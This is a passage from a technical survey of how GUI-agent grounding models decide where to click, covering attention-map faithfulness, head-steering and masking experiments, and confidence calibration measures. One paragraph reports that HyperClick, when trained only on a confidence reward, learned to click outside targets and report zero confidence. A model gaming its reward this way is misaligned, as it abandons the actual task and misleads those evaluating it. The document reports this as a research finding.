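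Painting over part of the screenshot before the vision encoder processes it would be more informative. Suppose the map peaks on the blank right half of a "Save" button. If painting over the label on the left moves the click but painting over the right half doesn't, the click depended on evidence outside the peak.

### Training towards a convincing map

Box supervision makes such errors of interpretation hard to notice, because it rewards a convincing map regardless of which cue the model used. Both models in the "Save" example would get the same low loss on the original screen. Action heads are also trained on the kind of human label that Jacovi and Goldberg exclude from tests of faithfulness.

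An explanation can be unfaithful and still help people. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, even though the highlights would not reflect how the system reached its answers. Similarly, a scattered click map might help users spot errors without showing what caused them.

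### Models that select before they predict

Jain and Wallace saw more promise in models that select a few words and predict from those words alone. The selected words then determine the output by construction. This seems close to how an action head works.

Pandey, Vashisht and Ramaswamy (2022) studied a similar design in *On the Interpretability of Attention Networks*. Each input was a mosaic of nine small pictures, one of which showed a car, a plane or a bird. A focus network scored the pictures and a classifier named the class. Training supplied the correct class but not the position of the relevant picture, so the researchers could check whether the focus network had learned to find it.

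With ordinary attention, the classifier received a weighted blend of all nine pictures. It classified 95.0% of mosaics correctly, but the focus network gave the relevant picture the highest weight in only 79.8%. So in at least 15% of mosaics, the answer was right even though the map gave an irrelevant picture the highest weight.

A simpler experiment with points on a plane shows how this can happen. The focus network learned to treat one of three classes as background, and the classifier learned to recognise that class from the resulting unusual blend. Together they were 100% accurate, even though the focus was correct only about 67% of the time.

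When the classifier received only the highest-scoring picture, its accuracy on the mosaics was 92.1%, and the focus was correct in 87.6% of them. The difference is about what guessing among three classes would produce when the focus was wrong. With strict selection, the map therefore shows which picture the classifier used, but not why the focus network chose it. For example, if that network picks out planes by the blue sky around them, the map will highlight the plane picture without showing that the sky was the reason.

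A GUI agent's action head corresponds to the focus network in a select-then-predict model. In that model, the selection helps explain a later answer, such as "plane", but the model doesn't explain the selection itself. For a GUI agent, the selection is the answer, apart from small later steps such as GUI-JEV's choice of a point inside the patch, so almost the whole decision to click is left unexplained.

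### What a user can conclude

Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any explanation of a complex model will be perfectly faithful, and propose judging how faithful each explanation is for a given purpose. A useful case from *ConClick* is an agent that is told to review an invoice's details but clicks "Pay now" instead of "Review details".

If the agent uses GUI-Actor without the verifier, the user can rely on the map to show that "Pay now" scored highest and whether "Review details" scored nearly as high. The user can then tell that the model chose the wrong element rather than missing the right one by a few pixels. With an offset step, the user would also need the final click point.

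Showing that the model relied on the pixels under the peak requires the painting test, and showing that it responded to the words "Pay now" requires a screenshot with the buttons moved or relabelled. A developer needs those answers to fix the error, because a model that confuses two phrases requires different training examples from one that favours a certain corner of the screen.

For a model that outputs click coordinates, an attention map doesn't reliably show even which button the model selected. The map from a chosen layer could peak on "Review details" while the agent clicks the button that pays the invoice.

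## Experiments that intervene on attention in vision-language models

An attention map shows where a model attended on one run, but not what it would have done if it had attended elsewhere. Suppose one attention head puts most of its weight on a gear icon, and the agent clicks the icon. That head may have located the icon, or it may attend there only after other heads have located it and contribute nothing to the click. The map looks the same either way. To tell the two apart, an experimenter can block that head's attention to the icon, leave the rest of the network alone and see whether the click changes.

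Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, distinguish two kinds of intervention on attention heads. Steering forces a set of heads to attend to a chosen region, which tests whether those heads can change the output. Masking stops them from attending to the image, which tests whether the model's output depends on them. A set of heads can pass one test and fail the other, because heads that can redirect an answer may play little part in how the model normally reaches it.

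### Redirecting the heads that follow a description

In *Gaze Heads*, published in June 2026, Rohit Gandikota and David Bau of Northeastern University looked for heads that track whatever part of an image the model is describing. They showed Qwen3-VL-8B, which has 1,152 attention heads, comic strips with six panels and asked about each panel in turn. Each time, they recorded how much attention the last token of the prompt paid to each panel. A head's gaze score is

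$$g = \frac{1}{6} \sum_{k=1}^{6} A_{k,k}$$

where $A_{k,k}$ is the head's attention to panel $k$ when the question is about panel $k$, averaged over 500 strips. A head that always puts 0.6 of its attention on the first panel scores 0.1. A head that moves the same 0.6 to whichever panel the question names scores 0.6.

Gandikota and Bau steered the 100 heads with the highest scores, about 9% of the total. Before softmax, they added a large number to the attention scores of the patches in a chosen panel and subtracted it from those in the other panels. They then asked the model what was happening in the strip, without naming a panel. A Claude model compared each answer with the strip and picked the best-matching panel.

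The answer matched the chosen panel in 83.1% of 3,000 trials, compared with 16.7% by chance. Steering 100 random heads from the later layers gave 14.6%, and steering every head gave 0.9% because the output turned to nonsense. Steering also worked in the middle of an answer. When the chosen panel changed every 50 tokens, the model kept numbering its panels 1, 2, 3, but described them in the order set by the steering.

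The same intervention worked less well on heads that earlier researchers had selected by other criteria. "Image heads" attend unusually strongly to the image as a whole, and "localization heads" concentrate their attention on a small area. The table gives the percentage of answers that matched the chosen panel.

| Heads steered | Gaze heads | Image heads | Localization heads | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
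| 10 | 45.3 | 10.0 | 24.3 | 9.8 |
| 50 | 63.2 | 36.2 | 41.7 | 15.7 |
| 100 | 83.1 | 69.0 | 60.2 | 14.6 |
| 200 | 73.0 | 58.2 | 58.8 | 13.5 |

The gap is widest with 10 heads, where the three criteria select almost entirely different sets. With 100, the image heads come within 14 points of the gaze heads, although the two sets share only 43 heads. Many different sets of heads can therefore redirect an answer.

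On ordinary photographs, steering the gaze heads to one object made the model name it in 76.5% of cases, compared with 25.9% when steering other heads. Toolbar icons are much smaller than comic panels, so the results for small objects are more relevant to GUI agents. For objects about 30 pixels across, close to the size of a single patch, the rates were 61.7% and 18.6%.

The intervention also changes how much attention the heads give to text. It leaves the scores of text tokens alone, but softmax weights have to sum to one. Suppose a head gives scores of 2 to a patch in the chosen panel, 1 to a patch in another panel and 3 to a word. Their weights are 0.24, 0.09 and 0.67. Adding 3 to the first score and subtracting 3 from the second changes the weights to 0.88, 0.00 and 0.12. Gandikota and Bau used 10,000 instead of 3, which reduces the word's weight to zero. The head can then no longer pass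 on information from the text, so the test may also measure how losing that information affects the model.

### Retesting the heads with more controls

In October 2026, Kadir and Sonntag, of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, examined how the method of finding heads affects which heads it finds. They varied three choices:

- the question, which either named a position ("the third panel") or described an object ("Find the truck")
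- the tokens whose attention they measured, which were the last token of the prompt, the words of the question or the words of the answer
- the images, which were comics or photographs

This gave 12 sets of 100 heads from Qwen3-VL-8B. Sets from two random halves of the same data shared 96 to 99 heads. Sets from comics and photographs shared a median of 84 heads, sets from different question types shared 55, and sets measured on different tokens shared 49. The heads that researchers identify as the ones a model uses to look at images therefore depend heavily on where the researchers measure attention.

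To test steering, Kadir and Sonntag placed four photographs in a grid and asked a multiple-choice question about them. They calculated the steering effect as the probability of the correct answer with the heads steered to the correct photograph, minus the probability with the heads steered to a wrong one. To test masking, they measured how far the probability fell when the heads could not attend to a photograph showing the answer, and subtracted the fall for an unrelated photograph. They compared each set of heads with at least 20 random sets that had the same number of heads in each layer as the original set.

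The table shows four of the 12 sets. The first two come from the method in *Gaze Heads*, and the other two from measuring the attention of the question's words when the question described an object.

| Heads found by | Steering effect | Random sets, mean | Masking effect | Random sets, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position, last token, comics | −0.003 | −0.039 | −0.009 | −0.002 |
| Position, last token, photographs | 0.159 | 0.092 | −0.002 | 0.000 |
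| Object, question words, comics | 0.173 | −0.086 | 0.116 | 0.002 |
| Object, question words, photographs | 0.148 | 0.147 | 0.126 | −0.001 |

Masking the gaze heads had no measurable effect, so the model did not need them for this task. Masking the two sets of heads found from the question's words did have an effect, 17 to 19 standard deviations above the average for 250 random sets. "Necessary" is still a strong word for these heads, because the model could usually answer correctly without them. Masking them lowered the probability of the correct answer from 0.995 to about 0.88.

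None of the 12 sets steered significantly better than its random controls. The steering effects of individual random sets ranged from −0.34 to +0.84, even though the sets were matched on the number of heads in each layer. Comparing the third set, at 0.173, with only one random set could therefore make it look far better or far worse, depending on the draw. When Kadir and Sonntag also matched the random heads on how strongly they attended to images, four of the 12 sets steered better than all 20 of their controls, while the masking results barely changed.

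This weakens the case that gaze heads are special, but it doesn't overturn the 83.1% result. *Gaze Heads* used a different task and tried other pools of control heads. The best of those pools, drawn from the lower-scoring half of all heads, reached only 38.6%. The comic experiment leaves open whether the model relies on gaze heads when nobody steers them.

The strength of the steering may also explain part of the disagreement. Kadir and Sonntag also used 10,000, but in a small trial they reduced it to 3. At that strength, the two sets found from the question's words had steering effects of 0.87 and 0.79, higher than all five of their random sets. The gaze heads found on comics had an effect of 0.31, compared with an average of −0.13 for their random sets. Weaker steering leaves the heads some attention for text, so it may be a better test of what they normally do, but five random sets are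 too few for a firm conclusion.

They also found that masking the important heads only at the words of the question and the answer options had the full effect, while masking them only at the last token had none. Information from the image had evidently reached the last token through those words. The special tokens in GUI-Actor and GUI-AIMA may likewise get the target's location through other tokens, which their click maps would not show.

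### Attention in models that write coordinates

*Decoupling What from Where*, from two Stanford researchers in October 2026, compares ways of giving a small GUI model the type of its next action, click or scroll. The model, Qwen2-VL-2B, writes coordinates as text. On 120 phone screens, the researchers measured attention just before the model wrote the vertical coordinate. In the versions that received the action type through a learned vector, 10 to 11% of the attention to the image fell near the target, compared with 2.6% if attention had been spread evenly.

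A baseline that did not receive the action type put slightly more attention there (11.7%), but only 25.8% of its predictions landed near the target, compared with 35.8% for one of the versions given more information.

When the researchers gave that better-informed version the wrong action type, its attention near the target fell from 11.1% to between 5% and 6%, and its accuracy also fell sharply. Attention and accuracy therefore fell together within this model, even though they did not match across models. But the wrong action type changed the model's input, so it could have affected each separately.

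These attention figures come from one training run and one layer, averaged over heads. The researchers also supplied the correct horizontal coordinate, which is half the answer, before measuring. When the model used its own horizontal coordinate instead, the share of attention near the target fell only slightly, to 9.2%. At the last token of the prompt, before the model had generated any output, the share was only about 4%.

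That is hard to reconcile with a claim the researchers cite from *What Happens Before Decoding?* (Lin, Shen and colleagues, 2026), that grounding is largely decided before the model writes any of its answer. Lin, Shen and colleagues tracked the attention of the latest token in Qwen3-VL-8B as the model answered ScreenSpot-Pro instructions. At the end of the prompt, attention was spread over several candidate elements. Once the model began its answer, attention narrowed to one region and stayed there. On wrong clicks, it remained far from the target throughout.

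The traces suggest that the model decides early, but they do not prove it. If attention is still scattered when the answer begins, the model might make its choice while writing the first token. Attention would also probably stay away from the target on wrong clicks no matter when the model made its mistake.

Lin and colleagues also ran the screenshot through the model a second time before it answered, supplying the patches that had received the most attention in the first pass. Accuracy rose from 65.8% to 70.1%. But supplying random patches instead gave 69.1%, so about three quarters of the gain did not depend on choosing the attended ones. More processing before the answer helps, but the experiment gives little evidence that the attended patches contained the decision about where to click. A more direct test would block the model's attention to the screenshot while it writes the coordinates.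 If the click stayed the same, the model must have chosen the location before writing them.

Steering attention has a small effect on such models. In *One Forward Beats Two*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that the middle layers of Qwen3-VL-4B often attend to the right region even when the click misses. They raised the attention scores of the region the model itself favoured by 5.5 and lowered all others by 5.5, which improved accuracy by up to 2.2 points. Doing the same for an equal number of random patches helped little and sometimes lowered accuracy, by at most 1.1 points.

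Liu and colleagues conclude that attention to the target region influences the click. The contrast with random patches supports this, but favouring random patches reduces accuracy surprisingly little. The change multiplies the weight of the favoured patches, relative to the others, by $e^{11}$, or about 60,000. When those patches are random, the target usually loses almost all of its attention, yet nearly every correct click stays correct. The model can hardly have depended on attending to the target where the team applied the change.

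### Three tests for an action head

No published study appears to have masked the target, swapped labels or replaced the special token's hidden state in a patch-selecting model to explain its attention map. The closest is a test in *GUI‑AIMA* that dropped some attention heads, but this seems to have changed only how the software combined the maps. Other researchers have changed the screenshots. Wang and colleagues altered web pages around a target, and *ScreenHaystack* (2026) places a target at many positions and finds that accuracy can drop sharply in some regions, even when the target is easy to see. Both studies measure whether the click is correct, which does not require examining an attention map.

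**Masking the target** applies the painting test described earlier to the whole element. For "close this window", an experimenter would paint over the close button. If the attention peak stayed in the empty corner, the model must have relied on the position or the surroundings. This is plausible because the *T2T Technical Report* (2026) notes that grounding models often return coordinates for a missing element when they expect it in a familiar place. Some patch will have the highest attention even when the target is gone, so the experimenter should also compare the patches' scores before softmax. Painting over an area of the same size elsewhere would show how much of the change came from the painting itself.

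**Swapping labels** would separate the effect of a button's text from that of its other features. Moving whole buttons, as in the earlier "Save" and "Print" example, also moves their icons and shapes. Swapping only the words leaves those in place, so the peak should follow the word "Save" only if the model relies on the text. The same method can test whether the model uses evidence outside the highlighted area. For "click the button above 'Email'", swapping the labels "Email" and "Phone" should move the peak to the button above the new position of "Email", although neither button has changed.

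**Patching the special token** would show where in the network the choice takes shape. The method, activation patching, copies a hidden state from one run into another. *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* (2026) contrasts it with training a separate classifier to read information from hidden states, which can show that the information is present but not that the model uses it. For *GUI-Actor*, the test could run as follows:

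1. Give the model a screenshot and "open settings", and save the ACTOR token's hidden state at one layer.
2. Give it the same screenshot and "close this window".
3. Repeat the second run, but replace the ACTOR token's state at that layer with the saved one.
4. Measure how far the map moves from the close button to the gear icon.

With $D$ for the gear icon's score minus the close button's score, the result is

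$$\text{recovery} = \frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{close}}}{D_{\text{settings}} - D_{\text{close}}}$$

If $D$ is 4 for "open settings", −4 for "close this window" and 2 after patching, the recovery is 6 divided by 8, or 75%. Repeating the test at every layer would show where in the model the token acquires the information that determines the click. Patching the word "settings" instead would show how much of that information comes through the instruction. Each layer and position needs another run of the model, which *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) identifies as the method's main drawback.

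At the last layer, GUI-Actor's recovery has to be 100%, and is therefore uninformative, because the instruction can reach the attention map only through that hidden state. In GUI-JEV, the patches' hidden states probably also contain information about the instruction, so a recovery below 100% at the last layer would show how much of the matching happened before the pointer made any comparison.

A variation would use one instruction, "open settings", and two screenshots that differ only in which corner contains the gear icon. The experimenter would save the ACTOR token's final state from the first screenshot and have the action head compare it with the second screenshot's patches. If the attention peak followed the icon, the state must describe what to look for. A peak that stayed in the old corner would mean that the state already specifies a place, so the language model must have determined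 where to click before the action head computed the attention map.

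## Whether the map's values can be trusted as probabilities

Softmax turns any list of scores into positive values that sum to one, so the fact that a patch distribution has this form is no evidence that a value of 0.8 means "right 80% of the time". *V2P* describes the distribution as the model's "belief" about where to click. If the values were reliable probabilities, an agent about to approve a payment could check how likely its click was to be right and ask the user when the figure was too low.

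### Measuring calibration and discrimination

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a model's confidence is from its accuracy. A tester sorts clicks into bins by confidence, then compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct clicks:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\big|$$

where $n_b$ of the $n$ clicks fall in bin $b$. Here are ten clicks in two bins:

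| Confidence | Clicks | Correct | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.6 | 5 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Each bin holds half the clicks, so the ECE is 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15.

AUROC measures discrimination by comparing each correct click with each wrong one. The six correct and four wrong clicks make 24 pairs. The correct click has higher confidence in 12 pairs and lower confidence in 2. The other 10 are ties, which count as half. The AUROC is therefore 17/24, or 0.71.

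A score can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Dividing all the model's confidences by ten would leave the AUROC at 0.71 but raise the ECE to 0.53. Reporting 0.6 for every click would bring the ECE to zero, since six of the ten are correct, but lower the AUROC to 0.5, no better than chance. Discrimination is enough for an agent that hands its least certain clicks to a person, but an agent that weighs a 3% risk of a wrong payment against interrupting the user needs calibration.

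### What the KL loss rewards

The KL loss in *GUI-Actor* does favour calibration in principle. Suppose the training data contains many toolbars with two gear icons, and the correct box for "open settings" surrounds the left icon in 70% of them and the right icon in 30%, with nothing to tell the cases apart. The average loss over these examples is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{a_i}\Big] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Big] - \sum_i \bar{p}_i \log a_i, \qquad \bar{p}_i = \mathbb{E}[p_i]$$

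where $p$ is the label distribution of one example, $a$ is the model's map and the averages run over all examples that look the same to the model. The first term does not depend on the map. The second is smallest when $a_i = \bar{p}_i$ for every patch, so the best map is the average of the label distributions.

For the two gears, that means 0.7 on the left icon and 0.3 on the right. If each icon covers one patch, the part of the loss that depends on the map averages 0.61. Raising the left icon to 0.9 would lower the loss on most examples but increase it so much on the others that the average would rise to 0.76.

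Each label distribution sums to one over the target's patches. In the best map, the values over an element's patches therefore add up to the probability that the element is the target, as long as the candidates share no patches.

### Why the peak and the entropy mislead

A single patch's value can't be read as a probability, because GUI-Actor's labels spread the weight evenly over the target. Entropy, a common measure of uncertainty, has a similar problem. It is $H = -\sum_i a_i \ln a_i$, which is zero when all the weight is on one patch and grows as the weight spreads out. The table shows the best map in three situations, with figures calculated from the loss formula rather than measured on a trained model.

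| Situation | Highest patch | Entropy | Largest region mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain of a 16-patch button | 0.06 | 2.77 | 1.00 |
| Coin flip between two one-patch icons | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 60% a 12-patch button, 40% a one-patch icon | 0.40 | 2.16 | 0.60 |

Judged by its peak or its entropy, the coin flip looks like the more confident prediction of the first two. Entropy fails because it adds two quantities together:

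$$H = H_{\text{elements}} + \sum_e P_e \ln n_e$$

Here $H_{\text{elements}}$ is the uncertainty about which element is the target, $P_e$ is the probability of element $e$, and $n_e$ is its number of patches. For the 16-patch button, $H_{\text{elements}}$ is zero, so the whole 2.77 comes from the button's size.

In the third situation, the peak also leads to the wrong click. The button's 60% is spread over 12 patches at 0.05 each, so the highest patch is the icon's single patch, at 0.40. A model that clicks there is right 40% of the time, although its map gives the button a 60% chance of being right. Against a 12-patch button, a one-patch icon has the highest patch whenever its probability exceeds 1/13, or about 8%.

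GUI-Actor's code drops all patches below 30% of the peak, a threshold of 0.12 here, so the button disappears from its candidates. The verifier can't recover it, because it drops everything below 20% of the peak, or 0.08.

Adding up each element's patches corrects both errors, but it requires knowing which patches belong together. The benchmarks provide a box only for the target, and an agent in use has no boxes. A web page's HTML or a separate element detector could supply them, though not always reliably. Joining neighbouring high-scoring patches, as GUI-Actor does, can merge two adjacent buttons.

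Even a perfectly calibrated region mass would be the probability that an annotator meant that element, not the probability that the click succeeds, since a click meant for the right icon can still miss it. Region masses also can't show that the target is absent unless an option such as MolmoPoint's no-more-points class takes part of the weight.

The exact peaks and entropies depend on the labels. *GUI‑AIMA* gives more weight to patches near the centre of the box, so a confident prediction has a higher peak and a lower entropy than with even labels. The region mass stays the same as long as the labels sum to one within the box. GUI-JEV's labels for small icons do not sum to one within the box, because they spill onto neighbouring patches.

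V2P's suppression loss favours some overconfidence. If the target is one of two one-patch icons, with probabilities of 70% and 30%, the KL loss alone is lowest when the map gives the more likely icon a value of 0.70. Adding the suppression loss with equal weight raises that optimal value to about 0.75.

### Why a trained model may still be miscalibrated

The derivation describes the best map for the training data, but a trained network may produce a different one. A large network can nearly memorize its training examples. Once it clicks correctly on almost all of them, it can still lower the loss by raising the values on the correct boxes. The values may stay high on new screens, where the model is wrong more often. New screens may also differ from the training data. GUI-Actor learned mostly from web pages, so the shares it learned may not hold in engineering software.

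Coordinate models can be badly overconfident, even though their loss for predicting the next token also favours true probabilities in principle. *How Many Pixels Is a Digit Worth?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) compares the average probability that a model gave to its response tokens with its accuracy. For MAI-UI-8B, the two nearly matched on ScreenSpot-v2, at 0.952 and 94.5%. On ScreenSpot-Pro, accuracy fell to 49.4%, but the average probability was still 0.939. That average is a poor estimate of whether the click is correct, partly because it includes formatting tokens, which are easy to predict.

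A common fix, temperature scaling, would also work for a patch distribution. It divides every score by the same number before softmax, and a developer chooses the number that makes the resulting values best match labelled examples. For example, dividing scores of 2 and 0 by two changes the values from 0.88 and 0.12 to 0.73 and 0.27. The same patch still has the highest value. But a number chosen for web pages may not work well for other programs.

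### Confidence from the digits

A model that writes its click as text produces no map, but it does assign a probability to every possible digit. Li and colleagues turn these probabilities into a confidence score called Place-Aware Coordinate Entropy (PACE). For coordinates of three digits, it is

$$\text{PACE} = -\frac{100\,H_{\text{hundreds}} + 10\,H_{\text{tens}} + H_{\text{units}}}{111}$$

where each $H$ is the entropy of the model's probabilities for that digit. The full score combines both coordinates in the same way. The minus sign makes a higher score mean more confidence.

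The weights address the same problem as region mass, because uncertainty about where to click within a button is harmless. If the model hesitates between 502 and 508, both clicks probably land on the same element. If it hesitates between 502 and 602, they may not. Li and colleagues give two examples from EvoCUA-8B, a coordinate model working in the statistics program Stata. (The entropies for the tens follow from the published averages.)

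| | Hundreds | Tens | Units | Plain average | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct click | 0.19 | 1.75 | 2.29 | 1.41 | 0.35 |
| Wrong click | 2.06 | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.92 | 1.90 |

The correct click looks less certain than the wrong one under a plain average, but more certain under place-value weighting. When Li and colleagues asked the model whether each click was right, it gave "yes" a probability of 0.98 for both clicks.

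### Confidence from repeated clicks

Another approach is to run the model several times and see whether its clicks agree. In *SafeGround*, Wang, Fan and Wang (2026) sample ten clicks from the model, count how many fall in each 14-pixel square and group neighbouring squares into regions. Their uncertainty score combines the gap between the top two regions, the entropy over all regions and how concentrated the clicks are. The method needs no access to the model's internal values, so it also works with commercial models, but it takes ten runs.

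SafeGround borrows GUI-Actor's rule for forming regions, including the 30% cut-off and the averaging, so it has the same bias towards small targets. Suppose six clicks land in six different squares of a wide button and four land in one square of an icon. The icon's square has a 0.4 share of the clicks and each button square has 0.1. The cut-off is 0.12 (30% of 0.4), so only the icon remains. The concentration measure, which has the largest weight in the combined score, then gives an uncertainty of zero, even though six of the ten clicks landed on the button.

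Li and colleagues compared these signals on ScreenSpot-Pro. The table shows the AUROC for three coordinate models.

| Signal | Cost in runs | EvoCUA-8B | MAI-UI-8B | UGround-V1-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACE | 1 | 0.857 | 0.790 | 0.900 |
| Plain average over the digits | 1 | 0.847 | 0.759 | 0.876 |
| Entropy of the whole response | 1 | 0.763 | 0.769 | 0.847 |
| SafeGround, combined score | 10 | 0.704 | 0.683 | 0.802 |
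| Asking the model if it is right | 2 | 0.435 | 0.760 | 0.736 |

PACE ranks first for all three, but weighting the digits by place value improves on a plain average by a mean of only about 0.02. In a separate comparison, the hundreds digit alone does nearly as well, with a mean AUROC of 0.847 against 0.851. The weights matter more on ScreenSpot-v2, where they add an average of 0.066 across eight models.

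If EvoCUA-8B skipped its least confident 30% of clicks on ScreenSpot-Pro, it would avoid 56% of its wrong clicks. PACE requires digits to be written as separate tokens on a fixed scale. Li and colleagues present PACE as a way to rank clicks, not as a probability.

Wang and colleagues also turn their ranking into a decision rule. They use labelled examples to choose a cut-off that, with 95% confidence, keeps the share of accepted clicks that are wrong below a chosen limit. This controls the error rate across accepted clicks but does not give a probability for any one click. The limits they could meet on ScreenSpot-Pro were too loose for tasks such as payments. The strictest limit in their main results allows 34% of accepted clicks to be wrong, and one of the six models could not meet any of the listed limits below 46%.

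The remaining clicks went to Gemini 3 Pro, a stronger general-purpose model. With GUI-Actor-7B on Qwen2-VL making the first attempt, the combined system scored 55.2%, compared with 40.8% for GUI-Actor alone. Gemini alone scored 53.3%, so most of the gain over GUI-Actor came from using a better model.

### Training a model to state its confidence

Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Trustworthy GUI Grounding via Self-Critiqued Reinforcement Learning*, train a model called HyperClick to write a number between 0 and 1 after each click. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for hitting the target and for stating a confidence $\hat{c}$ close to a target value $C$:

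$$R_{\text{confidence}} = 1 - (\hat{c} - C)^2$$

$C$ is zero for a click outside the box. Inside, it follows a Gaussian that equals 1 at the centre. With the best setting, it falls to 0.61 halfway to the left or right edge and to 0.14 at the edge. A click near the edge works as well as one in the middle, so a model that learned this target perfectly would assign low confidence to some clicks that were certain to succeed. Zhang and colleagues therefore say the target is not an absolute probability.

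A simpler target of 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss would reward the model for outputting its true chance of success. Zhang and colleagues also tried this target, but they compared it with the Gaussian by accuracy. On ScreenSpot-v2, the Gaussian target reached 93.7%, compared with 92.7% for the simpler one.

On ScreenSpot-Pro, HyperClick-7B had an ECE of 0.249, compared with 0.481 to 0.631 for three models without this training. Despite this large improvement, its confidence still differed from its accuracy by an average of 25 percentage points. When Zhang and colleagues used only the reward for confidence, accuracy on ScreenSpot-v2 fell to 2.1%, because the model learned to click outside the target and report a confidence of zero.

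HyperClick can also produce a heat map. Zhang and colleagues inserted positions from across a screenshot into the model's answer and had it output a confidence score for each. The scores are high around the correct element and low elsewhere. Unlike the values in a patch distribution, they do not have to sum to one, so all of them could be low when the target is missing.

### Attention as a warning sign

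*Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) presents ARGUS, the broadest comparison of confidence scores for clicking. It tests 27 methods on every pairing of four open-weight agents and four datasets. The agents are UI-TARS-1.5-7B, POINTS-GUI-G-8B and two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL. None is a patch-selecting system.

The attention-based scores did reasonably well but did not come first in any of the 16 combinations, where the best of them had AUROCs between 0.693 and 0.846. Scores computed from the model's hidden states came first in 13. On ScreenSpot-Pro, the best attention-based score for each agent ranged from 0.779 to 0.846, and the best hidden-state score from 0.877 to 0.889. Most of the winning hidden-state methods train a small classifier to tell correct clicks from wrong ones, so they need labelled examples from the agent being scored.

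These results provide little evidence about patch distributions. The three leading attention-based scores use mixing attention to trace how uncertainty passes from one written token to the next. Kumar and colleagues also tried the entropy of the attention weights, which is closer to the entropy of a click map, but it did not reach the top group. The methods' ranking also varied between models, so the best score for a coordinate model may not be the best for GUI-Actor. A classifier trained on the ACTOR token's hidden state would be an obvious candidate for GUI-Actor.

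ARGUS also shows that a good ranking doesn't make scores reliable as probabilities. On OSWorld-G, several hidden-state scores had an expected calibration error (ECE) above 0.40 even after being converted to probabilities using labelled examples.

### What has been measured on a patch-selecting model

Nobody appears to have published an expected calibration error (ECE) for a patch distribution, so the idea that patch-selecting models are better calibrated than coordinate models is an assumption.

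The one relevant result on discrimination comes from Wang and colleagues, who applied SafeGround to GUI-Actor-7B on ScreenSpot-Pro. The AUROC was 0.816 with Qwen2-VL as the backbone and 0.779 with Qwen2.5-VL. The four coordinate models in the same test scored between 0.634 and 0.806. The two GUI-Actor models therefore ranked first and fourth out of six, which gives patch selection no clear advantage.

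The result also doesn't directly test the map's own values, because the score comes from ten sampled clicks. Wang and colleagues do not explain how they obtained different clicks from GUI-Actor, which computes its click from the map by a fixed rule. They also report no token-probability baseline for GUI-Actor and did not use the patch distribution instead. Used alone, the gap between the two best regions had an AUROC of 0.484 for the Qwen2-VL version, slightly worse than chance. Comparing the two brightest spots on a GUI-Actor map may therefore tell a user little about whether the click is right, although that also needs testing on the map itself.

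Some maps may be underconfident. In Kim and colleagues' retrained versions of GUI-AIMA, the correct element's average region mass on ScreenSpot-Pro was at most 17.3%, although the models clicked correctly more than half the time with a zoom step. Suppose accuracy without zoom was 45%. If the maps were calibrated, the clicked elements would have an average region mass of about 45%, and the correct clicks alone would bring the correct element's average to at least 45% of 45%, or about 20%. This evidence is weak, because the accuracy without zoom is a guess and the way the study counted partly covered patches could have lowered the 17.3% figure.

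Ai2's two models would allow a better test because they were trained on the same screenshots, but MolmoPoint-GUI-8B selects patches while Molmo2-GUI-8B writes three digits per coordinate. An experimenter could run an element detector on each ScreenSpot-Pro screenshot, add up MolmoPoint's patch values within each element, and use the clicked element's total, or region mass, as the model's confidence. Molmo2's confidence would be its PACE score. The AUROC would show which model's confidence better separates right clicks from wrong ones. To compute the ECE, the experimenter would first have to convert the PACE scores to probabilities using separate examples, and should do the same for the region masses.
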